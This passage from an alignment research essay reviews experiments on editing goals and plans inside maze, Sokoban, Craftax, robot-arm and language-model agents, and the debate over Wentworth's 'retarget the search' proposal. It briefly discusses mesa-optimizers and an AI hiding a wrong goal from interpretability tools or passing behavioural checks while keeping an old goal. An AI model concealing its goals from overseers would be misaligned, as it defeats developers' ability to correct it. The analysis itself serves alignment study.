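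During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. Training therefore rewarded both the goal "go to the cheese" and the goal "go to the top right", much as the agent rewarded for reaching red doors could learn to seek doors or red things.

When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places split at a fork, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese should hardly matter to a planner, because walls may make a nearby piece of cheese a long walk away. The researchers are less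 certain that this distance affects the network than that walking distance does. If it does, the network is more likely to go to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the walk is no shorter. That would be typical of what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness.

### Marking a new place for the cheese

A stage about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids as they moved the cheese, and found eleven channels in which high values followed it. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive numbers appears wherever the cheese is.

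To check that these channels influence the mouse's route, they ran the network on one maze and replaced the eleven channels with values recorded in another. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, though they also seem to carry a little other information about the maze. The effect looks smaller when averaged over all squares instead of only the forks. Across 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's location in the other maze was random and 0.88% when it was the same.

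The researchers then made a much smaller edit, setting a single number in channel 55 to +5.5 at the point corresponding to a square of their choice. They left the other 32,767 numbers at that stage unchanged. In many mazes, the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen area. In others, it did not go there, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

To measure this over many mazes, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated a score from the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ of the *t* moves on the direct path to that square:

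score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven channels. These scores are not success rates. Suppose a path has ten moves, nine of them certain, and the network takes the right turn at the only junction 1% of the time. The mouse almost never takes the path, but the score is still 0.01^(1/10), or about 0.63. If the network took the right turn half the time, the score would be 0.93. An average near 0.65 is therefore compatible with frequent failure at some squares.

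The result depended strongly on the target's position. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and the unedited network tends to take it toward the top right. Scores were highest for squares on or near that path and fell as the target moved away from it. When the researchers copied in values from a maze with cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Still, editing the seven most effective channels raised the average score at every distance from the path. Scores were also lower in larger mazes.

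Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese, and they call the retargeting partial. The network is a little like Flint's tree, which has a copy of its target in every cell, but changing one copy in the network has a visible effect.

These scores are not enough to calculate retained competence, which would require training a second network to reach squares all over the maze and counting how often each network reaches its target. The comparison with real cheese does show that the edit redirected this network less well than an ordinary change to the maze can.

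### A Sokoban agent with a readable plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The version used here has an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward alone, without a model of how the game works. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and all three run three times before each move. Networks of this kind solve more puzzles if they are made to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests they use the time to plan.

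To find the plan, the researchers asked two questions about each square: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will the agent next push a box off it? Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts the answer from the 32 numbers stored for that square. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies each number by a weight specific to that answer and adds up the products. It then picks the answer with the highest total.

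Probes that used the network's memory did far better than probes that used only the board. With only 160 weights, a probe is too simple to work out a plan on its own, so the memory must already contain much of it. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often early in a game. The routes became more accurate while the agent stood still. The arrows often cover a whole solution, whereas the evidence of look-ahead in chess networks concerned a few moves.

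### Making the agent take the long way

A correct prediction does not prove that the network uses the plan, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan. To change a square's planned direction to "left", they added the probe's 32 weights for "left" to the 32 numbers the network stored for that square.

The test puzzles each have a short route and a long one. In the *Agent-Shortcut* levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the *Box-Shortcut* levels, it can push one box to a target by either route. The unedited agent takes the short route. The edit adds "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also adds the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it.

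The researchers made 200 levels of each type by mirroring and rotating 25 designs. An edit counted as a success only if the agent took the long way and solved the whole puzzle. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of about the same overall size. The table gives the success rates for edits to each layer, with the standard deviation over five repetitions.

| Layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, probe | Box-Shortcut, random |
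|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in the Agent-Shortcut levels, and their results varied greatly. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short path can steer the agent away from it. This fits another result from the same experiments, where removing the "never" part of the edit reduced the success rate sharply in these levels but much less in the Box-Shortcut levels. The clearest evidence is therefore the Box-Shortcut result in the third layer, where the probe's edit succeeded about twenty times as often as a random one.

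Editing the agent's plan can also improve it. The researchers built 200 levels in which the obvious first move pushes a box into the mouth of a corridor and shuts the agent out. The agent solved none of them without extra time to compute. When the researchers edited its plan to include stepping into the corridor, or pushing the box out of the way, it solved levels that it otherwise failed.

### How Sokoban networks build their plans

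In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a separately trained network with the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly mark future moves. One might have high values on every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer puzzles. The drop was only 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels in the same way, and 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the plan channels.

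The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

1. It marks a first move next to each box and a last move next to each target.
2. At each pass, small sets of weights called *kernels* extend these marks by a square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

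The network therefore evaluates alternatives and drops bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They also tested their channel labels by changing values to make the agent choose a different move. Edits to the channels for box and agent moves worked 88% of the time. Edits based on linear probes worked 82.5% of the time for box moves and 20.7% for agent moves.

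In another test, the researchers gave the network two unfinished routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. So the network usually takes short routes because it finishes them first, not because it directly prefers them.

Training penalized the agent slightly for every step, but the channels that hold the plan contain no such penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with values that differ slightly from its training reward. The evidence for a search is strong, but it is less clear that the network represents an objective, as the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires. The strength of a mark acts as a score for part of a plan, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be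 built into the kernels that start routes at targets. If so, the network can compare plans without storing its goal in a separate place where someone could change it.

### Belief, plan or goal

An edit can send an agent somewhere new by changing its information about the world (loosely, its beliefs), its plan, or its goal. In Sokoban, these three kinds of edit would have different results.

| What the edit changes | Example | Where the boxes end up |
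|---|---|---|
| Belief | An empty square registers as a target | A box may go to that empty square |
| Plan | The route to a target goes the long way round | On the targets |
| Goal | Boxes belong in corners | In corners, in any puzzle that allows it |

The maze edit looks most like a change of belief about where the cheese is. The eleven channels normally track the cheese's location, and the edit produces similar activations at a location with no cheese. The rest of the network then responds roughly as it would to real cheese. If so, the edit is more like tampering with the thermostat's sensor than turning its dial.

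A second experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's internal values with the cheese present and with it removed, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. In most of the mazes they describe, the network then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. That limit would not be expected if subtracting the vector weakened a general tendency to seek cheese.

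However, the network's behaviour can't fully settle the question, because the network uses the cheese's location only to go there. The thermostat's wall display and the robot arm's grip on the box could reveal when those systems had false information, but the maze network has no comparable second task. One could therefore also say that channel 55 holds a destination, which the sight of cheese normally sets. To separate the two readings, researchers could train a network both to reach the cheese and to report which half of the maze the cheese is in. An edit that changed the route but left the report correct would have changed the destination, while one that changed both would have changed the belief.

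Even if the channels do hold a destination, editing them can only specify a position on a 16-by-16 grid, which can't express goals such as "stay away from the cheese" or "visit every dead end".

Another of their edits comes closer to changing what the network pursues. The researchers altered a maze so that a path led further up into the top right corner, and recorded how the network's internal values changed. Adding this difference in the original maze made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. They suspect that it raises the priority of going there, which would be like raising the weight of water for the robot at the fork. But the difference comes from a maze with an extra path, so adding it might instead make the network represent the corner as easier to reach than it is. If the difference simply set a priority, subtracting it should have made the mouse less likely to go to the corner,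 but it did not. Going to the corner was also already one of the network's two habits, so the edit would at most have changed the balance between them.

The Sokoban edit changed how the network got the boxes onto the targets but clearly left the goal the same, since the edit counted as a success only when every box ended up on a target. Bush and colleagues also had to choose the squares separately for each puzzle and repeat part of the edit at every step.

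The "never" part may also have worked partly by changing a belief. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, walls block a route by putting negative values into the channels that hold the plan. If "never" has a similar effect in the other network, then that network plans as if the edited squares contained walls. It is hard to separate beliefs from plans in a network that stores both in the same numbers.

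### What a change of goal would require

A more convincing experiment would give the network a different kind of goal and make the same edit in every puzzle. For example, researchers could try to make a Sokoban network push boxes into corners. They would have to find the edit on one set of puzzles and test it on others, without giving the network the corners' locations or a route to them. In the maze and Sokoban experiments, the researchers instead chose the place or the route for each case, a choice that a system with a new goal should make for itself.

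The corner goal is a hard test because it conflicts with the original one. A box in a corner is usually lost, so training teaches a network to keep boxes out of corners, and any habits that help it do so would interfere with the new goal. After the edit, the number of boxes on targets should fall. Probes should still read the positions of walls, boxes and targets correctly, since otherwise the edit might only have scrambled the network's information. Comparing the edited network with a second one trained from the start to fill corners would show how much competence it retained.

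Taufeeque and colleagues describe kernels that start a route at each target. These are a better candidate for editing than the eight channels that mainly mark the targets, because writing a false target into those channels would be another change of belief. If someone changed the kernels to start routes at corners, the rest of the network might build plans for the new goal. That would mean editing weights instead of activations, probably in several layers at once, and the network might still fail because of what it has learned about avoiding corners.

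Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, start from a new reward instead of a place or a route. They run a trained network several times and score each run by the new reward. For each decision, they calculate how a small change to the network's internal values *h* would have made the chosen action *a* more likely, given what the network observed, *o*. They then average these changes, giving more weight to actions that led to a high reward:

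v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here G is the reward that followed the action, b is a baseline for comparison, and ∇ₕ is the direction of change in *h* that raises the probability fastest. The result, v, is a fixed list of numbers. Adding a multiple of v to *h* whenever the network runs changes the network's behaviour, and leaving v out restores the original network.

They tested the method on a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the same destination. The network had learned only to reach the destination, and it took the upper route 43% of the time. An edit fitted to a reward for the upper route raised this to 82%, while the average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps. An edit for the lower route raised its share from 57% to 83%. Retraining the weights on the same data raised the upper route's share to 86% and the lower route's to 92%. The edits therefore produced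 about 91% of the improvement from retraining for the upper route and 74% for the lower one.

Three existing methods hardly changed the route. They use differences between the network's internal values in runs that took one route and runs that took the other. At the fork, the network's input is the same whichever route it is about to take, so there is no difference to find. The cheese vector avoided this problem because it compared two pictures, one with cheese and one without. Such a comparison is well suited to changing what a network represents about its surroundings, but it can't isolate a preference between two actions in the same situation.

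This edit is closer to a change of goal than the other two, because a reward produced it and no one specified the moves. But the destination stayed the same, so the network kept its original goal and gained a preference about how to get there. The grid also has only one real choice, so an edit that amounts to "turn up at the fork" would produce the same results as a general preference for upper routes.

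Poupart and colleagues also edited a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players rated around 1500. They fitted a separate edit for each of three tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic. One tactic was the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. On new puzzles, each edit multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, slightly more than retraining did, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. The edits therefore worked on positions outside the fitting data, which the corner experiment would also require. But they made the network better at finding good moves in ordinary chess and did not give it a new aim. The method accepts any reward that can be calculated from a game, so researchers could try using it to turn this network into a pawn keeper.

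## The proposal to align an AI by retargeting its search

Before either group had edited its game-playing network, Wentworth had proposed the same kind of edit as a way to make advanced AI safe. Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its developers or users want. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) observed that many plans for doing this were complicated, and that their supporters usually added that good interpretability tools (tools for reading what a network represents internally) would make everything work better. He argued that with good enough tools, developers could skip the complicated plans, find the AI's search and give it the right goal. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

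### Two assumptions and three steps

The proposal assumes that the AI already has a concept that would make a suitable goal. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds that learn about the same world come to use much the same concepts. If that is right, a capable AI will represent something that its developers would accept as a goal, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). The proposal also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search inside the AI, which would make the AI a mesa-optimizer that can be given other goals.

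Developers would then take three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the intended target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Make that concept the goal of the search.

Suppose a household robot's search is aimed at the network's internal code for "the owner presses the approval button". The developers find the network's code for "what the owner intends" and replace the old code with it. The robot keeps its knowledge and planning ability, and now uses them to do what the owner intends.

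Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be good to pursue, and inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system has that goal. When the maze agent learns to seek red things instead of doors, inner alignment has failed. Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem because developers set the goal directly. The outer problem remains, since someone still has to choose the goal. He considers retargeting real progress, and compares other plans to a shell game that moves the hard part from one black box to another.

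Wentworth also lists weaknesses. The developers would probably have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts, and some targets may be easier to express than others (he guesses that "user intention" is easier than "human values"). They would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming, so that the AI never became capable with the wrong goal. He would not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

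One reader added that an AI with the wrong goal might hide it from the tools. Another suggested running the tools from the start of training, to find the goal before the AI can hide it.

### Shah's two architectures

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, called the idea an interesting baseline but gave two reasons for preferring the complicated plans. They don't require the AI to contain a retargetable search, and he thought it probably wouldn't contain one. They can also use weak interpretability tools. In one such plan, debate, two AIs argue against each other before a judge. A debater that can only show which of its opponent's neurons are active might still warn the judge that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information. Wentworth agreed that these two points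 were the source of their disagreement.

Shah doubted the search assumption because search takes a lot of computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten plans, or a million, but then finding a good plan depends mostly on how those plans are produced. Suppose that one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ is good enough. Finding it takes about 332 bits of selection (log₂ 10¹⁰⁰), and choosing the best of a million plans supplies only about 20. Whatever proposes the million plans must supply the other 312. If the proposer has learned to propose plans for the old goal, changing the goal used in the final choice only selects the best of a million plans that don't suit the new goal.

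Wentworth replied that search need not mean examining plans one by one, and pointed to A* and problem relaxation. Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind.

| | Search as a subroutine | One large search |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | The system picks a useful subgoal, runs a search for it and carries out the result | The system searches for the plan that best serves one fixed objective, then takes the plan's first action |
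| Shah's doubt | The part that picks subgoals needs aligning, and it may not be a search | The search has only ever served one goal, so training would fill it with shortcuts for that goal |

Stockfish illustrates the doubt about the single large search because its trained evaluation helps only with winning. Shah asked why gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step, would not produce similar shortcuts.

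Wentworth said he was imagining something like the subroutine, with much of the choice of subgoals happening inside the search. This surprised Shah, who didn't see what the overall objective of such a system would be. Some part of it decides what to search for next, and retargeting seemed to him to mean replacing that part with a fixed goal. He asked why training hadn't already installed a fixed goal, namely reward, if having one would not cripple the system.

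Wentworth answered that only the "outermost call" needs retargeting. When a program solves a problem by running itself on smaller problems, each run is a call, and the outermost call is the one that started the rest. A trip from Los Angeles might produce these calls:

- Get to Seattle
  - Get to Sacramento
    - Get onto the motorway
  - Get from Sacramento to Seattle

If someone replaced every goal in the list with "Portland", the system could no longer plan how to reach the motorway. If they replaced only "Seattle" in the top line, it would set new subgoals for reaching Portland.

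Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, although he was unsure where its concepts would be. But he expected real systems to be closely fitted to their training domains, with search playing a smaller role.

The reply leaves part of his question open, because the final goal could still be built into the routine that makes the outermost call. If that routine always started with Seattle during training, changing the goal might require rewriting the routine. How hard this would be depends on how much else the routine does.

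### Whether a person could be retargeted

Shah also asked whether someone who could read and edit an adult's brain could easily retarget that person's search, and said he expected not. Wentworth answered "basically 'yes'", and cited his colleague, who had done many different jobs successfully. He added that the result would be quite unlike a human being, because a person with one fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly. Most people act out of habit most of the time and wouldn't know what to aim their search at if asked.

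The colleague's record is good evidence that people accept many subgoals, but it is little evidence about any outermost goal. He presumably had his own reasons for doing his job well. An employer's request relies on such reasons and doesn't change them. If the request conflicted with them, he might refuse. A real test would have to change those reasons, and it isn't clear that a person has a single outermost goal that someone could overwrite.

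Even if the edit worked, the person might lose some competence, for the same reason that Carlsmith's animal lover would probably do worse at factory-farm work. So Shah and Wentworth may disagree less than their answers suggest. Shah expects trouble because people's skills are specialized, while Wentworth claims only that the search could be given a new target.

### Does training favour search?

The main argument that training produces search is that search is compact. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple policies, and that a search is a compressed version of the policy it produces. The network can store a method for finding good actions instead of all the actions. On the five-by-five grid, a planner was far more compact than a table covering every set of target squares. A search can also identify what matters in its surroundings while it runs, so training has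 to build in less of this information.

Wentworth explains the preference for compactness by counting networks. If a policy depends on fewer weights, the others can take any value, so more networks implement that policy and training is more likely to find one. For example, if each weight has 16 possible values, a policy that depends on ten more weights is about a trillion times rarer (16¹⁰). He adds that varied training tasks favour a few general parts over many specialized ones, and that solving subproblems favours a search that accepts any goal.

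Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that a short program can be very slow. The usual measure of compactness, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, however long it takes to run. By this measure, one of the best ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order. Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Training instead looks for the weights that give the best results within a fixed amount of computation, which Vendrov illustrates with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory.

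That makes 5 billion operations. A network that compared 1,000 plans would have 5 million operations for each. If proposing and scoring a batch of plans took ten steps in sequence, the network could improve on its first batch only four times. A network that didn't compare plans could use all 5 billion operations to compute one answer. So Vendrov expects training to produce bundles of heuristics, or something else that people have no good intuitions about.

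He also doubts that training favours short descriptions at all. He thinks gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, a measure of size that has no direct connection to the length of a program. A reader defended the counting argument, saying that simpler behaviours fill more of the space of possible networks. Vendrov's counterexample is a network that consists of a single square grid of weights. Some simple behaviours fill more space than any one complicated behaviour, but there are so many complicated behaviours that a random grid almost certainly has one. The bias towards short descriptions then has almost no effect.

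Vendrov limits his claim to processes that evaluate many candidates, and he allows that training may produce systems that compare the current state with a desired one, like a thermostat. He expects search where there are few shortcuts, such as in randomly generated mazes. He also suggests that evolution may have favoured search in animals because a genome has to be short, whereas current networks have far more weights than they need.

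Some of the dispute is about the word "search". Vendrov thinks that a person who solves a problem by analogy, after considering a few dozen possibilities, is hardly searching, but this is search by Wentworth's looser definition. Retargeting needs a process that accepts a wide class of goals, however few candidates it examines, so a network that hardly searches in Vendrov's sense could still be retargetable. But handling many goals takes up capacity that the network could otherwise use for the goal it was trained on.

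Later evidence supports a middle position. The Sokoban networks show that training can produce a search within a fixed amount of computation. However, Sokoban offers few shortcuts, so it is the kind of task where Vendrov would expect search. The chess networks look ahead, but researchers have not shown that these networks compare many lines of play. No one has found a place inside the networks for either game where they could write a different final goal.

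### Writing the target in the system's concepts

Even if a network contains a retargetable search, the developers still have to write "what the user intends" in the form that the network uses. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes this as a translation problem with two unsolved halves. On the network's side, researchers have to discover which internal structures represent things. They usually decide in advance that the units of meaning are single neurons or directions in the space of internal values, then find that each unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that they chose the wrong units. On the human side, they need a description of the target that is precise enough for engineering, and he thinks ordinary language is too imprecise for that.

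Existing editing methods fall short of this. One of them, ROME, can change a single fact in a language model, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wentworth treats ROME as the obvious starting point for retargeting but says it doesn't work robustly enough.

The translation doesn't have to be exact. Let u(x) be the true worth of an outcome x, and let v(x) be its worth according to the target that the developers wrote. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks x̂, the best outcome by v, while x* is the best by u, then

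u(x̂) ≥ v(x̂) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

If a target scores every outcome to within 2 points of its true value on a scale from 0 to 100, the outcome with the highest score is at most 4 points worse than the best one available. Making a target that accurate for every outcome is difficult. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of useless tacks when planners judged it by the number of nails, and big useless lumps of metal when they judged it by weight. Each measure had been a fair guide to the value of ordinary production, but was useless for judging what the factory made to satisfy it. A strong search is likely to find such cases because it selects for high scores, and the outcomes that a target overrates score higher than they should.

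A network may also represent a concept only as finely as its training required. If every door in training was red, the network may have one concept that covers both doors and red things. Pointing the search at that concept doesn't determine what the agent will do about a blue door. As the AI learns more, the concept could come to mean either doors or red things.

Wentworth hopes that the world determines many concepts. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he gives the example of a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their motion, until only the energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box are useful for prediction. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both should use those quantities. A commenter objected that love and humour are different, because they depend on how human minds work and may not be natural concepts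 for an AI. How people's values would change with more knowledge and reflection may depend on this too. The developers would then have to aim the search at something indirect, such as what people would want after more thought, and the commenter doubted that an AI would form that concept without being taught it.

As of December 2025, retargeting the search was still the last step of Wentworth's plan, and nearly all his work was on the theory of abstraction that should come before it. He considered the question of how networks represent the structure of the world "wide open". Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it.

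### Attempts to find and change a goal

Some researchers have tried the proposal on small agents. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) describes an agent that trained alternately to pick up a blue key and a purple one. At first it needed more than one training period to learn either task, but later it relearned each within a single short period. The researcher took this as a sign that a separate part of the network held the goal, and planned to find and edit that part so that the agent would collect yellow keys. Fast relearning does suggest that the two tasks share much of the network, but the researcher had switched the goal by retraining the agent, not by editing its network.

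*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) went further with an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent has about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps, earning rewards for achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. Many tasks depend on others (a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood), so the game seemed likely to encourage reasoning that could serve several goals.

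The researcher first trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement or the next item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the agent's observations, because those observations often show what to do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's internal values did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent score as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy. An agent that received the transplants for two goals mostly pursued both.

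These edits change few weights, but finding them took 5% as many steps as the original training, and each new goal needed its own retrained copy. The goals were also things the agent already did or that helped it in the ordinary game. The researcher concluded that the transplants probably strengthen reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no reasoning process that could serve an arbitrary goal.

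Edits have been most successful in robots that take instructions. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked in simulation with π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the black bowl on the stove, and another black bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal values into a list of features. Near π0.5's input, they replaced features typical of "stove" with those typical of "wooden cabinet" and left the instruction unchanged.

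The arm then completed the cabinet task in 20 of 20 runs. It never completed the task when random features were written in instead. An unedited arm given the cabinet instruction also succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, so R is 1. The method was less reliable elsewhere. In the mirror-image scene, the same number of features redirected the arm in only 8 of 20 runs, though a larger set worked in all 20. In one scene with groceries, random features redirected the arm in 5 to 14 of 20 runs. A simpler edit, which added twice the average difference between the two phrases' internal values, worked in 8 to 10 of 10 runs in the bowl scenes.

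Edits to the goal word worked only in the network's early layers. The network has 18 layers, numbered from 0, and the edits worked up to layer 6 when the goal was a location and up to layer 2 when it was an object. When the researchers also replaced the values for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, edits worked up to layer 13. The goal apparently starts in one place and then spreads to others, so the network has a clear goal slot only near its input.

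*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a related result for robots without a real instruction. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words and edited a single layer. The edit made four robot networks, including π0.5, choose the intended task, but it failed on a fifth. They computed each edit from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, so it could only restore a goal the robot already pursued.

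These robot experiments carry out the third step of Wentworth's proposal under easy conditions. The designers had built in a place for the goal, and the new goal was another instruction that the network could already follow. None of the experiments located a search process inside the network, and none inserted a goal outside the robot's training.

### If the system has no slot

For an amortized policy trained toward a single goal, the proposal fails at its second step, because there is no search to find. Wentworth's partial answer is that if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one may not be very dangerous. The searchless chess network is consistent with this, since it plays strong chess but can do nothing else. Nobody knows whether a policy could be as capable across many fields as this network is at chess without any process that accepts new goals. Even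 if the policy needed such a process for its subgoals, its final goal might still not be stored anywhere it could be replaced.

The developers could retrain a policy like this with a new reward, perhaps one based on a concept found inside the network, such as its representation of a satisfied owner. But retraining brings back the inner alignment problem, which retargeting was supposed to eliminate. The policy might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the owner's satisfaction in training. Transplanting weights has the same weakness, because the weights come from a copy that learned its goal through retraining.

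One reader of the proposal suggested using the tools only to read the goal. If the goal was wrong, the developers could restart training with different settings and check the result. This would help with a system whose goal is readable but hard to change, but not with a policy like the single-goal grid table, where no entry represents the goal.

An amortized policy that takes its goal as an input is better suited to the proposal. The third step needs a slot for the goal, and the robot experiments suggest that such a slot can work without any known search behind it. However, the policy could use "what the owner intends" as a goal only if training had taught it to act on goals of that kind, whereas a general-purpose search should be able to plan for a goal that nobody had prepared it for.

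The riskiest case may be a system that combines a search with habits from its old goal. If developers changed the goal of the search, the habits could still produce plans for the old one, or actions that bypass the search. In Stockfish, a programmer can look for such remnants in the code. In a network, the developers would need tools good enough to show that no important reasoning bypasses the part they edited. Without such tools, they would have to check from the system's behaviour that it had stopped pursuing its old goal as well as started pursuing the new one, and a system that was hiding its old goal could pass that check.

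## Language models given goals in words

A language model is a network trained to continue text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Developers can give it a new goal by writing the goal in the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers, so they don't have to search inside the network for a place to put the goal. Replacing "maximize profit" with "minimize emissions" changes two words of the prompt and none of the network's weights. A language model agent is a program that describes a situation to such a model, carries out the action the model writes, describes the result, and repeats.

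A sentence can also express many goals that the robot arm's coordinates could not, so a language model agent appears to pass the retargetability test over a wider range of goals than a policy that accepts only destinations. But the model may pursue some of these goals badly, and training may have given it dispositions that stay the same whatever the prompt asks for.

### An agent on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour and internal representations of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, moving one square at a time. It received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square.

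The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. They made 10 grids for each combination and ran the agent 10 times on each, stopping a run when it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. They used A* to find the optimal moves from each square and counted how often the agent chose one. It did so 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. On open floors all of its moves were optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were.

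Mirroring, rotating, or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, left the task equally difficult and made no statistically significant difference to any measure of the agent's performance. The swap is a small retargeting, since the agent then has to reach the square where it used to start.

Another set of grids, with two equally short routes to the goal, allows a rough estimate of retained competence (R). The agent reached the goal within 30 steps in 75.5% of runs. A planner would always reach it, so R is about 0.76, assuming that random moves would almost never succeed.

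Performance was much worse when most of the grid stayed hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a leading model at the time of the test, also backtracked needlessly and entered dead ends. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the models had not trained on similar problems. A prompt can therefore express a goal that the model understands but pursues badly, much as someone could give the robot with successor features a weight for bread even though its predictions left bread out.

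### A map inside the model

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict from its internal values whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares on 11-by-11 grids, while a small neural network identified 75.7%. The decoded maps showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids, but they often missed walls.

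These readings came from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote out its reasoning. After the reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, but a probe for the agent's plan predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before the reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. Before the reasoning, the probe also predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

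The decoded maps help to separate mistaken beliefs from weak pursuit of the goal. When the researchers planned routes on them, they found that an average of 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the map were accurate. The agent may have been heading for the goal with a mistaken picture of the grid. But its moves overall fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probes recovered only part of the information that guided it.

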